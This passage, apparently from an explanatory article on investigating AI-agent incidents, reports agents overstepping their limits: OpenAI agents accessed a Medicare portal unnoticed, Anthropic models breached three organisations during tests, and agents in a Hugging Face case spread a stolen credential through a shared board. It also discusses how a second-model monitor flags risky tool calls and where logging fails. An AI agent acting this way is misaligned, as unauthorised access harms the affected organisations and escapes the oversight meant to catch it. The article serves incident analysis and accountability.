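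In the other test, OpenAI ran recordings from the incident through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This is useful evidence about detection, but it can't show what the agents would have done after a blocked call. Persistent agents might well have tried another approach.

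Wijk and colleagues also did not set out to establish how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to cover both questions and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Incidents found later

OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier, so its monitoring had not led it to recognise the access at the time. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI already had a record of the access. If its stored transcripts contained it, the logging had worked and someone only needed to search them. If the evidence came from the portal's operator, OpenAI's logging may have failed too.

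On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest incident, but a company may know about an incident well before announcing it. To judge Anthropic's monitoring, one would need to know when it first noticed the incidents. Judging its logging would require knowing which transcripts it had kept, how it searched them and how many relevant cases the search was likely to miss.

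### Reporting the whole trajectory

An incident report that gives only the date, the model and the harm would leave out most of what investigators needed in the Hugging Face case. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that incident reports describe an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to the harmful state. The paper draws on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. It is mainly about attacks on agents, but it suggests that such descriptions could also be used for incidents that agents cause, and gives the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as examples.

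They call for any available message histories, execution logs and details of connected systems. They also go beyond the incident-analysis framework of Ezell and colleagues by asking for records of every read from and write to an agent's memory, the points at which one agent delegated work to another, and the communication between agents. For Hugging Face, the communication between agents would have been essential. A single agent's tool calls might show that it used a stolen credential, but the board showed which agent had found the credential and how hundreds of others came to use it.

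The proposal does not settle what such a report is for. Engineers may want to reproduce an incident, while a court needs unaltered evidence. These aims can conflict, because rerunning an agent may change the systems that investigators want to preserve.

Privacy and trade secrets also limit what a report can contain. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, for intellectual property reasons. Readers therefore can't check most of the excerpts behind the conclusions. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to balance such restrictions against the needs of companies, courts and other users of a report.

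Combining records from several systems is also difficult in practice, because their clocks may be out of sync and copies of the same data may differ. A slow compromise may last longer than the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs, so records of its first steps could be gone before anyone recognises the incident. The experts also warn that the reporting system could leak data or become a target.
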